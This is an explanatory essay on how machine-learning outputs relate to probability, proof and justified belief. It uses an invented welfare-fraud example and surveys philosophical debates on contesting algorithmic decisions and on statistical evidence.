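# Machine predictions as probabilistic claims: probability, proof and justified belief in automated decisions

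## Predictions, probabilities, proofs and beliefs

Machine-learning models are computer programs that learn rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Banks use them to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, police forces to match faces, and welfare offices to select claims for investigation. A model's output is correct only with some probability, which is often high but sometimes surprisingly low. Institutions often record the output and act on it as if it were an established fact.

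Whether they are entitled to do so depends on what supports the output. The support may be only a statistical probability. It may be a proof, either a formal one, which derives a statement from axioms, or a cryptographic one, which shows that data are intact or came from a particular source. Or it may be a justification, which entitles a person to believe what the output states. Philosophers, statisticians, computer scientists and lawyers have each worked on part of this subject, but they use some of the same words differently. Data-protection lawyers call a record "accurate" if it is not wrong or misleading about a fact, while engineers use "accuracy" to mean the share of test cases that a model gets right. Engineers also use "knowledge" to mean organised information, whether or not anyone understands it.

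### What a model returns

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as spam and genuine mail. It computes a score for each case, and a further step compares the score with a threshold to assign a label. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page from the manual of the free machine-learning library scikit-learn, treats these steps as separate problems, estimating how probable each class is and deciding what to do about it. Similarly, two people can accept the same forecast of rain but decide differently about taking an umbrella because one of them minds getting wet. In scikit-learn, the default threshold is 0.5 when the score is an estimated probability and zero when it is on some other scale. The developers warn that these defaults may not suit the task.

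A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the model assigns 0.90 to "Canberra" and 0.06 to "Sydney". About six runs in a hundred will then name Sydney, in a sentence as fluent as the correct one. The text does not show these probabilities, and even a reader who could see them would learn only how probable each token was as the next one, not how probable it is that the finished sentence is true. A true statement that can be worded in many ways has its probability divided among those wordings, and a falsehood that people often repeat may receive a high probability.

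Engineers call all of these outputs predictions. The international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines a prediction as the primary output of an AI system when it receives input, and notes that it need not concern the future. Its examples include translating a text and diagnosing a power failure that has already happened. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) gives the example of a network that returns the word METASTASIS for a patch of tissue. When a program at a border returns "this face is X", that is also a prediction, even though it concerns a present fact. The wording is misleading because it sounds like a report, whereas most readers will allow for error in something that sounds like a forecast, such as "will probably default on the loan".

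### Ten thousand benefit claims

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A welfare office receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its model flags 90 of the fraudulent claims and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The model flags 90% of fraudulent claims, a figure statisticians call recall, and only 5% of honest ones. Yet of the 585 claims it flags, only 90 are fraudulent and more than five in six are honest. The model's precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is therefore 15.4%.

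Most people expect a higher number, because they overlook the base rate, the share of fraud among all claims before the model has sorted any of them. Bayes' rule brings it in:

P(fraud | flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154

Odds make the same calculation easier to follow. Before the flag, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. A flag is 18 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones (90% against 5%), so the odds after it are 18 to 99, a probability of 15.4%. The flag is informative, since it raises the probability from 1%, but the probability remains low because fraud is rare. If a tenth of all claims were fraudulent, the same model with the same error rates would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 450 honest ones in every 10,000, and two in three flags would be correct.

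Overall accuracy is a poor guide to any of this. The model labels 9,495 of the 10,000 claims correctly, about 95%, while a program that flagged nobody would score 99% and catch no fraud. The Information Commissioner's Office, the United Kingdom's data-protection regulator, makes the same point in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), part of its guidance for organisations that use AI. Its example is a filter that marks every message as spam. Where nine in ten messages are spam, the filter is 90% accurate but lets no genuine message through.

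### Two readings of a probability

The 15.4% is a fact about 585 claims. What it means for any one claim depends on what a probability is, which the mathematics does not settle. Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933 require only that no probability is negative, that what is certain has probability 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. They do not specify what the numbers measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) surveys several answers, including physical tendencies and degrees of evidential support. Of all the answers it surveys, two matter most for the outputs of models.

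On the frequency reading, a probability is a proportion, so the probability of fraud among flagged claims is the number of fraudulent flagged claims divided by the number of flagged claims. Anyone with the counts can check it. But the figure describes a group, known as the reference class, and each claimant belongs to many groups. One person might be a flagged claimant, a flagged claimant with two jobs, and a claimant who has never missed an appointment, and the proportion of fraud may differ in each group. Richard von Mises, one of the theory's founders, concluded that a probability of death for a single person has no meaning.

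The other reading makes a probability a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 that some person has or ought to have. Credences can apply to a single case. Bruno de Finetti and others measured them by bets: a person's credence in a statement is p if she would either buy or sell, at price p, a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Bets also provide an argument that credences should obey the probability axioms. Suppose a caseworker has a credence of 0.2 that a claim is fraudulent and 0.7 that it is honest, and sells one bet on each at those prices. She takes in 0.9 and must pay out 1 whichever way the case turns out. She would avoid this sure loss if her credences added up to 1, but she could still be wrong about the claim. Consistency alone permits almost any opinion about the facts, including a credence of 0.99 in fraud and 0.01 in honesty.

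A further principle links the two readings. If all someone knows about a case is how often cases of its kind have a given outcome, her credence in that outcome should equal that frequency. A caseworker whose only relevant information about a claim is that it was flagged should therefore be 15.4% confident that it is fraudulent. The principle stops applying once she has other relevant evidence. If she reads a payslip that explains the claim's odd figures, for example, her confidence should no longer be 15.4%. The principle also does not determine which group's frequency she should use.

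### Belief, truth and justification

To believe a statement is to accept it outright as true. The statement is true if things are as it describes them, however confident anyone is. The claimant either hid income or did not. Philosophers disagree about how belief relates to credence, or degree of confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005), some reduce belief to a high credence, some reduce credence to a belief about probabilities, and some treat the two as related but distinct states. This matters for automated decisions because, if belief is just high credence, a score from a model with few enough errors could be enough for an official to make a finding. If belief is a different state, a high score may make the official confident without giving them grounds for stating that the claimant cheated.

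Knowledge requires more than true belief. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a hypochondriac named Hal believes purely out of anxiety that he has a fatal illness, and happens to be right. Hal does not know that he is ill, because he is right by luck. The traditional analysis therefore adds that the belief must be justified. Edmund Gettier showed that justified true belief is still not enough. In a well-known case of this type, Henry drives through country full of barn façades, looks by chance at the only real barn, and believes that there is a barn in front of him. His belief is true and his eyesight is good, but he would have been wrong if he had looked at any of the neighbouring façades. Most epistemologists agree that he does not know there is a barn in front of him.

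A belief can also be justified but false. Julia believes she was born on July 15 because her birth certificate, her medical records and her whole family give that date. If the date is wrong because someone misread the clock on the night she was born, her belief is false, but she is still justified in holding it.

Philosophers give two main accounts of what justifies a belief. Evidentialists hold that it is the believer's evidence, so Julia's belief is justified by her documents and testimony, while Hal's is unjustified because he has no evidence. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain how. The accounts can differ in the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, stimulated to have exactly the experiences of a normal person. If justification depends only on how things seem from the inside,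 the brain's beliefs are as well justified as anyone's. On a simple reliabilist account they are not, because nearly all of its beliefs about its surroundings are false.

Reliabilism gives a sharp result for the welfare office. A caseworker who believes "fraud" whenever she sees a flag will be right 15.4% of the time, so the flag is no source of justified belief in fraud. A caseworker who believes "honest" whenever there is no flag will be right in 9,405 cases out of 9,415, or 99.9%. One and the same model is thus a poor source for one conclusion and an excellent one for another, and a general statement that "the system is reliable" hides the difference. (The excellent figure owes much to the base rate, since believing in everyone's honesty without any model would be right 99% of the time.)

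### Four kinds of assurance

| What stands behind a statement | What it assures | What it leaves open | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Most statements with this backing are true, or a well-informed person should be confident of this one | Whether this one is true | A 90% forecast of rain |
| Formal proof | The statement follows from its axioms, or a program meets its specification, the exact written account of what it must do | Whether the axioms or the specification fit the world | The sum of two odd numbers is always even |
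| Cryptographic proof | Data are unaltered, came from the holder of a certain key, or are the result of a certain computation | Whether the data are true | A phone checks the maker's signature before it installs an update |
| Justified belief | The believer is entitled to the belief, through reasons or a reliable source | Whether the belief is true | Julia's birthday |

A formal proof is the strictest kind of proof, and probability theory reflects this by giving every logical truth a probability of 1. But a claim can have probability 1 without being a logical truth, and no number of favourable cases amounts to a derivation. A cryptographic proof also rests on assumptions, mainly that nobody has stolen the key and that the underlying mathematical problem is as hard as experts think.

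Each of the four can occur without the others. Suppose that nine in ten people with Hal's symptoms had the disease. The probability would then be high, but Hal has never heard the figure and believes out of dread, so he would have neither a justification nor a proof. Julia has a justification without a proof. If hospital staff in her town misdated most births that year, the frequency of correct dates among certificates like hers is also low, but on the evidentialist account she remains justified as long as she does not suspect this. A signature shows whose key signed a letter even if the letter is entirely false and no sensible reader believes it. A proof that a program meets its specification justifies no one's belief if nobody has read it, and the specification may itself describe the wrong behavior.

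The welfare office could acquire both sorts of proof and leave its claimants no better off. Engineers might verify that the program computes exactly the score the specification describes, and a digital signature might show that no one has altered the case file since the program wrote to it. Even with both proofs, 495 of the 585 people flagged would still be honest.

### From score to case file

One of those 495 is a woman with two part-time jobs whose pay varies from month to month. Irregular income was common in the past fraud cases the model learned from, and it gives her claim a score of 0.71.

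The first misunderstanding can arise before anyone has simplified anything, because a caseworker who saw that number might mistake it for a 71% chance of fraud. The scores put claims in a useful order, but they cannot in general be read as probabilities. The office flags every claim that scores above 0.5. If the scores were calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities agreed with frequencies, more than half of the flagged claims would be fraudulent, but only 15.4% are.

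The office then applies a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, her claim falls on the same side as one that scored 0.51 and one that scored 0.99. An office that weighed the harm of missed fraud against the harm of a wrongful accusation might well have chosen a different threshold, but it needs one because it must either open an investigation or not. If the office then discards the score, nobody can later tell a borderline case from an extreme one.

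The software then labels each case "flagged", "high risk" or, in less careful offices, "fraud". Only "flagged" describes what happened. None of the labels includes the 15.4% figure, which is a property of the whole batch and appears, if anywhere, in a technical report that caseworkers do not open.

Finally, someone copies the label into the claimant's file, where "fraud indicator: yes" appears alongside her date of birth and address as if it had been checked in the same way. An official in the housing department who opens the file a year later cannot tell that the date of birth came from a certificate and the fraud indicator from a program that is wrong about most of the people it flags. According to the ICO's guidance, which has been under review since June 2025, records should mark such outputs as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts" and include information on the data and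 on the system that produced them.

If the office trains a new classifier on its old records, the woman's entry may also serve as an example of fraud. Engineers call such reference labels "ground truth", though ISO/IEC caution that the term does not imply agreement with the real world. We know the true number of frauds in the invented case only because it is stipulated. A real office learns, at best, which of the claims it investigates are fraudulent, and may never find out about frauds its model missed, like the ten in this example.

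### Epistemic humility and the views in dispute

Epistemic humility means claiming no more certainty than the evidence supports, and staying open to correction. In the woman's case, the office would record something like "flagged by the model on this date; about 15 in 100 such flags prove correct; not yet investigated", and would have a way to amend the entry when her payslips arrive. Humility does not require doubting everything, because an office that professed deep uncertainty about the 9,415 unflagged claims would also misstate its evidence.

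Nearly everyone in the debate would accept that much, but they disagree about what more an institution owes, or may do, when it acts on an output. Some hold that an output about a person is a claim, so whoever relies on it owes that person reasons and a chance to contest it. Others object to judging one person by statistics about other people, however high the probability, and cite hypothetical cases about lottery tickets and prison yards in which near-certainty does not seem enough for a verdict. Reliabilists reply that a system with a good enough record can justify belief even if nobody can state its reasons. Decision theorists would have officials use an output only as a probability to weigh against how bad each possible mistake would be, and not as grounds for belief.

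## The case for treating outputs as claims that people can contest

A person who hears a claim about herself can deny it, ask for reasons or produce evidence against it. According to the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026), in *Prophecy*, a book about prediction from ancient oracles to AI, predictions tend to take these replies away. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Facts belong to what has already happened.
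2. A prediction sounds like a description of the future. Since the future has not happened, the prediction is at best an educated guess.
3. Predictions about people often work as commands, because they tell someone what to do.
4. A person whom an institution turns away because of a prediction therefore has nothing to argue against.

Véliz makes this whole argument on a podcast of the legal publication Lawfare, *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026). Lawfare warns that its automatically generated transcript may contain errors. Her wording of the first step varies. In her book, facts belong to "the present and the past", according to a passage quoted in Martin Cohen's review for The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026). On the podcast and in her interview with Nigel Warburton, *The best books on Prophecy*, they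 belong only to the past. The book's version is safer, since a present circumstance, such as a claimant having two jobs, is presumably also a fact.

She does not reject prediction as such. She checks a weather app every day, and she praises the use of AI in the search for new antibiotics, where a model predicts how molecules will interact and researchers then test the promising ones in the laboratory and randomised trials. In her view, this work is scientific because of the testing, not the AI. She also argues that a forecast about a person, unlike a forecast of rain, can help to bring about what it predicts. In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news* (2026), an essay for *The Economist*, she writes that people are agents who can defy their odds.

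The antibiotic example suggests a more lenient rule than her argument does. If prediction is acceptable wherever someone tests the result before relying on it, a welfare office could use a flag as a reason to look at a claim, as long as nobody treated the flag as a finding. The comparison is imperfect because an investigation, unlike a lab test on a molecule, takes up a claimant's time and causes them worry.

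### Whether the future is open

Cohen objects that some statements about tomorrow are plainly true, such as "two plus two will still be four" and "the sun will rise in the east." Arithmetic is a weak counterexample, since it holds at all times and Véliz is concerned with events that could go either way. Philosophers call statements about such events future contingents and have argued about them since Aristotle.

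In chapter 9 of *On Interpretation*, Aristotle considers the statements that there will be a sea battle tomorrow and that there will not. Suppose that every statement is already either true or false. If it is already true that there will be a battle, it seems that nothing the admirals do tonight can prevent one, and if it is already false, nothing they do can bring one about. Either way they have no reason to deliberate, which Aristotle found absurd. On the traditional reading, he concluded that neither statement is true yet and neither outcome is inevitable, although it is inevitable that one or the other will happen. Véliz sides with this view in claiming that there are no facts about what does not yet exist.

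Many philosophers instead find a mistake in the reasoning about the admirals. It is trivially necessary that if "there will be a battle" is true, there will be a battle. The fatalist needs the much stronger claim that if the statement is true, the battle is necessary, and this does not follow. On their view, the statement can be true today because of what the admirals freely choose tomorrow, much as a statement about yesterday is true because of what the admirals chose yesterday.

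Those who side with Aristotle have to revise some part of logic. Jan Łukasiewicz gave future contingents a third value halfway between true and false, but in his system "there will be a battle or there will not" also gets this middle value, though it looks certain. Richmond Thomason avoided this by counting a statement as true only if it holds on every course the future could still take. The whole statement about the battle passes that test, although neither half does on its own.

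The idea of an open future is also hard to reconcile with probability. If credence is confidence that a statement is true, a person who knows that no statement about tomorrow's weather is true today should apparently have zero credence in rain, even if the sky is dark. She can avoid this by measuring her confidence that the statement will turn out true, but then she accepts that a prediction can turn out right or wrong, which is what forecasters need. Véliz seems to accept this too, since she describes a good prediction as a hypothesis that someone later confirms or denies.

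A bank does not need to settle the logicians' dispute over whether it is already true or false that an applicant will repay. Even if there is a truth about this, nobody at the bank knows it. That is reason enough for caution, and the bank should record its prediction as an estimate.

Many outputs are not about the future. In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a conversation with Caroline Green, Véliz describes all machine learning as prediction because, she says, a model fills in blanks, whether the blank is the next word, part of an image or a weak point in a supply chain. This is close to the engineers' usage, in which a prediction can concern any time. But her argument starts from the openness of the future in the ordinary sense. It therefore does not apply to whether a patch of tissue contains a metastasis or whether a claimant hid income last year, which are matters of present or past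 fact.

A model inferred both the fraud flag and the loan forecast, and nobody has checked either inference. An argument that began there would cover outputs about the past, present or future. It would also bring out a practical difference, since an investigator can already check the flag against last year's payslips, but nobody can check the forecast until next year's repayments are due.

### Forecasts and orders

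Véliz draws on J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* to explain how a prediction can be a command. Austin pointed out that some sentences do something other than describe the world. An official who declares a couple married is marrying them, and a parent who tells a child to clean her room is giving an order. Véliz thinks predictions often work this way too. "It's going to rain tomorrow" amounts to "take your umbrella", and a teacher who tells a student that she is going to fail does something to her besides stating an opinion.

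But an order cannot be mistaken. It can only go unobeyed. If the day stays dry, people complain that the forecaster got it wrong, which would make no sense if she had merely told them to carry umbrellas. Ordinary descriptions of the present also move people to act: "the ice is thin" will make a skater turn back, and it still describes the ice. Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, such as ordering or warning, from what she brings about by saying it, such as alarm or a cancelled picnic. Most of Véliz's examples show only that predictions have effects of the latter sort. (In the *Economist* essay she writes more carefully that predictions are "closer to commands than descriptions".)

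The comparison works better inside an office. If the welfare office requires staff to investigate every flagged claim, a flag does function as an instruction to them. Its force comes from the office's rule. In a research project with no such rule, nobody would have to act on an identical flag. A claimant should therefore be able to demand an answer from the people who adopted the rule.

### What there is to argue against

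Véliz gives two reasons for thinking that a rejected person has no reply. On the podcast, she says that predictions are neither verifiable nor falsifiable. In the essay, she objects that decisions to reject people rest on a machine's pattern-matching and lack "clearly defined criteria".

The claim about falsifiability is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with her description of predictions as hypotheses. "This borrower will default within two years" is easy to check after two years. A 30% chance of default is harder to check because it is compatible with either outcome, but it can be tested across many borrowers. If a model gives 1,000 people a 30% chance of default, about 300 should default, and if 600 do, the model is wrong.

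But such a test needs outcomes, and a lender sees repayments only from the people it lends to. Véliz makes the same point about employers, who never find out whether the applicants they turned away would have been good at the job. So institutions often have no evidence of their errors about the people with the most reason to complain.

Proof that one person was wrongly flagged does not refute a well-tested figure. Suppose the woman with two part-time jobs proves from her payslips that her claim is honest. Her evidence contradicts the word "fraud" in her file and removes the reason for suspecting her, but it is still true that about 15 in 100 flags prove correct. Someone refused a bank loan has no equivalent evidence, because he cannot prove in advance what he will repay. He could still argue that the bank has confused his records with another person's, that its figure is unsound for people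 in his circumstances, that it should not count his postcode, or that a 30% risk is no good reason to refuse. But he usually has neither the information he needs to make these arguments nor anyone obliged to listen to them.

One of Véliz's own examples supports this reading. When the pandemic prevented British students from sitting their exams, the government used an algorithm to predict their grades. Nobody could check the predictions, since the exams never took place, but students contested them by protesting in the streets, and the government gave way. Véliz attributes this to how public and collective the case was. Most people who lose out to an algorithm either don't know one was used or face it alone.

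### Who makes the claim

A claim needs someone to answer for it. A person who asserts something commits herself to its truth, and others may ask her to defend it or take it back. Philosophers disagree about whether a program can do anything like this.

Epistemologists have traditionally held that only humans can testify, meaning pass on knowledge by telling someone something. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller (2020) propose a category of "quasi-testimony" for machine outputs that play a similar role under suitable conditions. They use "quasi" because machines work only in restricted contexts, make different kinds of errors from humans and have no moral worth.

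In *AI Assertion* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two conditions for assertion. The asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those who deal with the asserter must be able to sanction it. A language model trained only to continue text fails the first condition. They think further training for correctness might fix that, but the model would still fail the second. Véliz is harsher about description. She argues that chatbots predict which reply a person will accept, and so calls them "the ultimate bullshitters", borrowing Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to truth.

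In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024) look at how children learn to assert things and suggest that chatbots produce proto-assertions, which fall between noise and full assertion.

Much of this matters less than it seems to when the decision is about a person. A nurse who writes "fever" on a chart asserts something, even though the thermometer does not. When the welfare office writes to a claimant that she hid income, the office has made a claim and owes her its reasons, whatever philosophers conclude about the software. The hard cases arise when text goes straight from a model to the public. The company that runs a chatbot has not endorsed any particular sentence, and perhaps nobody has read it before the user does. Williams and Bayne find it unsatisfactory to treat the chatbot as speaking for the company, as a spokesperson would.

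*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich 2026) proposes a rule for what machines may display, leaving aside the question of what they can mean. A system in a high-stakes field may assert or deny something only if it supplies a certificate, which consists of grounds that the public can inspect and challenge, such as cited records together with an auditable computation. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". A high probability can be part of a certificate but is not enough on its own. Jülich takes the idea from L. E. J. Brouwer, who would not call a mathematical statement true until someone had constructed a proof of it.

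Designers could easily miss that a system following the rule will sometimes have to return "Undetermined". A fraud detector that answered yes or no to every claim, with a sound certificate for each answer, would be a complete method for settling whether any claim is fraudulent. No office has such a method, so designers cannot remove the "Undetermined" answer by adjusting a threshold. The welfare office's model has only a score to support each flag, so under the rule it could not assert fraud in any of its 585 flagged cases. That seems right as a rule about assertion, but officials must still decide whether to pay an undetermined claim or hold it back.

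### Explaining and justifying

Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to put their interests and values to those who decide about them, and to pursue those interests within an institution. Knowing the rules lets people plan around them, and knowing how an official applied the rules lets them spot mistakes. A claimant who doesn't know that irregular pay raises her score can do neither, and she won't think to send in her payslips. This argument for contestability applies to fraud flags as well as loan forecasts, because it doesn't depend on whether an output concerns the future or on what machines can assert.

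When people can't contest an automated decision, mistakes they could fix in a minute can go uncorrected for a long time. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes software that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-funded carer. When the form asked about foot problems, an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee.

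The institution's obligation to the person is less obvious. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguish explanations from justifications in *Beyond Explainability* (2022). An explanation describes how a system produced its output and need not refer to anything outside the system. A justification argues that the decision is good according to an outside norm, such as a law or policy. Contesting a decision means arguing that it is bad according to such a norm. "Irregular income raised your score above the threshold" is an explanation. It could be accurate even if the decision were indefensible, because the office might have no legitimate reason to penalise people for irregular income.

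Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further and hold that the right that matters is a right to justification. They rely on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the transfusion service will test it, and donating is less trouble than seeing his doctor. His motive explains what he did but does not justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting patients at risk.

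They think the usual tools for explaining complex models supply neither sort of reason. One of these, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. A straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere, so the factors that the tool reports to one rejected applicant may not be those it reports to another. (If the line is accurate close to his own case, though, an applicant might still learn which small changes would have helped him.)

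Another tool, SHAP, divides an output among the model's inputs by a rule from game theory, which Babic and his co-authors illustrate with a shared taxi. The ride costs $20 for two. Alice would pay $10 by herself, because she has a better passenger rating, and Bob would pay $15. If Alice books first, she accounts for $10 and Bob adds $10. If Bob books first, he accounts for $15 and she adds $5. Averaging over the two orders gives

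Alice: (10 + 5) / 2 = $7.50  Bob: (10 + 15) / 2 = $12.50

SHAP approximates the same calculation, with inputs such as income and age in place of the passengers. The shares add up correctly, but a claimant cannot use this kind of arithmetic to find out whether the office should count irregular pay at all.

A rule also needs a justification, even if it is easy to understand. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating donated organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the system would trust it less. A justification would have to appeal to reasons such as how badly each patient needs the organ and how likely the transplant is to succeed. People would have to supply it, because Babic and colleagues think moral reasoning should not be handed over to a program. They would require a justification for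 sensitive decisions about scarce resources, but not for each trade an automated trading system makes. In many cases between these, they would make one available on request.

Their model is the appeals court. An American appeals judge generally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what really moved the trial judge. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but an appeals court can accept the facts because both sides have already fought over them at trial. The woman with two jobs has had no trial, so if a clerk entered her wages twice, even an excellent justification for checking irregular incomes won't help her. She needs to know which figures the program used. To contest a decision, people need both a justification of the rule and enough explanation to check how the office applied it.

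### The opacity of human decisions

Defenders of automation can reply that caseworkers are opaque too. A caseworker who turns down a claim may be tired or prejudiced without knowing it, and the reasons she writes down may have little to do with why she turned it down. Babic and his co-authors agree that the human mind is much like a black box. It might therefore seem unfair to demand reasons from software that we cannot get from people.

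*When is automated decision making legitimate?* disputes the comparison between models and individual human decision makers. Models that decide about loans, jobs or benefits usually replace bureaucracies, which developed written criteria, reasons and chances to object partly to restrain the individuals who work in them. The chapter quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". If that is right, the safeguards exist because human minds are opaque, so that opacity cannot justify removing them when a model takes over. Officials had to state grounds that someone else could examine, not give a true account of their own thoughts, so meeting the requirement does not take an ability that people have and software lacks.

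Actual bureaucracies often fall short of this, as the chapter acknowledges. A model can sometimes make an institution's purposes clearer. The chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on the rules American housing authorities use to allocate assistance. The authorities placed veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's purpose, and they rarely gave a reason. To train a model to do this, officials would have had to write down what they wanted it to predict, and applicants could then have challenged that choice.

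## The case against judging one person by statistics about others

The welfare office's flags are wrong more than five times in six, so a flag alone clearly should not count as a finding of fraud. Suppose the office buys a much better model, and 99 of every 100 people it flags have cheated. Many philosophers and lawyers would still say the office may not conclude from the flag alone that a particular claimant cheated. Their reasons come from a puzzle about evidence that is older than the use of machine learning in courts and welfare offices.

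### Ninety-nine guilty prisoners

A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the only guard. One takes no part, and no evidence shows which one. Hank was in the yard, so the probability that he is guilty is 99%, yet hardly anyone thinks a court should convict him on that basis. Sune Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, compares this with a case in which an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time testifies that Hank took part. Most people would let a court convict on her word, even though it makes his guilt less probable than the statistics do.

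(The comparison needs some care. "Right 95% of the time" has to mean that 95 of every 100 people she identifies are guilty, and the court must not also know that 99 in 100 took part, since the two pieces of evidence together would be stronger than either alone.)

Vincent Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, discusses a well-known civil case. A bus hits Jones, who cannot identify it. She sues the Blue Bus Company because it runs 90% of the buses in the area. American civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely true than not, so 90% should be more than enough. But most people think she should lose unless she has further evidence, such as a witness who saw a blue bus.

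The puzzle also arises outside court. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be almost certain that it has lost, but many people deny that she knows this before she sees the result. If she reads the winning number in a newspaper, they agree that she knows, even if the newspaper is as likely to have misprinted the number as her ticket was to win.

On what Holm calls the Rational Threshold View, a belief is justified whenever the evidence makes it probable enough. If that is right, a court that may convict on the eyewitness's word may also convict Hank on the 99% statistic. Holm says that epistemologists widely reject the view, largely because of cases like these. But a defender of the view can reply that these reactions are mistaken, so anyone who trusts them has to explain what the eyewitness provides that the statistic does not.

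### What the statistic lacks

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that the statistic lacks sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if its holder would most probably not have held it had it been false. If Hank had been the one who stood aside, the court would still have known that he was in a yard where nearly everyone attacked the guard. If that fact was enough to convince the court of his guilt, it would have convinced the court even though he was innocent. A belief based on the eyewitness's testimony is sensitive, because she would probably not have named Hank if he had done nothing.

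Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, follow the philosopher Martin Smith in raising a problem for the sensitivity test. If the eyewitness is mistaken, Hank is innocent and she has named him anyway, so her evidence fails the test. Whether it passes therefore depends on whether he is guilty, which the court is trying to find out. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher answer that evidence needs to be sensitive only when the claim is true.

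Duncan Pritchard's test is safety, or how easily the belief could be wrong given the evidence. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* summarizes the test as saying that evidence justifies a belief only if the belief is true in every nearby possible world where we have that evidence. A nearby world is a way things could easily have gone. The 99% fails the test because very little would have to change for Hank to be the prisoner who stood aside. The eyewitness does better if it takes unusual conditions to mislead her. If she gets one person in twenty wrong for no particular reason, it seems she could easily be wrong too.

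Smith's own proposal is a test called normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if it would take more explanation for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. If Hank turns out to be innocent, there is nothing to explain, because one of the hundred had to be. If the eyewitness named him and he turns out to be innocent, her mistake needs an explanation, such as bad light or a grudge. The test does not measure how often errors happen. Someone who knows that a lottery will turn a screen green 999 times in 1,000 has nothing to explain if it turns blue, but someone who saw green and then learns that the screen was blue does. Schmidt and colleagues prefer this test because a court can apply it without first knowing whether the witness is right.

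In an example from Lara Buchak that Holm uses, your phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were, and you know that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. You should be about 91% confident that Jake took it, but he could protest that you know something only about men in general. Buchak argues that blame requires belief, because how much we blame someone depends on how bad the act was and not on how sure we are that he did it. A court that is 99% confident that Hank is guilty cannot hold him responsible for 99% of a murder. It must either treat him as a murderer or not, and to treat him as one it must believe that he is one. Buchak's argument explains why a high credence is not enough for blame, but we still need one of the other tests to explain why 99% confidence does not justify the belief.

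Bolinger doubts that statistics have any special defect. On her account, an inquirer may treat a question as settled only when new evidence is unlikely to change her confidence much and the remaining doubt makes no difference to what she should do. The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence has to be. Clearer security footage could reduce the court's confidence in Hank's guilt from 99% to zero. Relying on group statistics also puts every innocent member of the group at risk, which makes a mistake worse. If she is right, the same kind of statistic might settle a question where little is at stake.

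### Holm's Merit Argument

Holm extends the puzzle from verdicts to loans, medical examinations and other things that institutions allocate. He calls a feature a merit property if having it is what makes a person merit the resource. His Merit Argument runs, slightly simplified:

1. If a decision-maker should give someone a resource if he has a certain feature, that feature is a merit property for the resource.
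2. If a feature is a merit property, the decision-maker must be justified in believing that the person has it.
3. Purely statistical evidence does not justify that belief.
4. An algorithmic decision-maker that has only such evidence therefore cannot meet the requirement.
5. So it should not allocate resources on statistical evidence alone.

He supports the first premise with a story about a bank that lends to people with full-time jobs. The bank looks up who has one and marks those applicants for approval, but then its computer breaks and it loses the information, so it uses an algorithm to predict from other data who has a full-time job. The bank's evidence has changed, but applicants still earn the loan by having the job, not by having a high probability of having one. He relies on Buchak for the second premise. He argues that allocating something on merit means judging what a person deserves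 given what they are like, which requires a belief about what they are like.

Holm's main cases are these:

- **Loan.** A bank predicts from an applicant's credit history, employment and demographic details whether she will default.
- **Mistreatment.** A county receives a growing number of calls about children and uses an algorithm to decide which ones a caseworker should follow up. Hannah scores 3 out of 10, meaning that three in ten children with records like hers suffer mistreatment, and nobody visits her.
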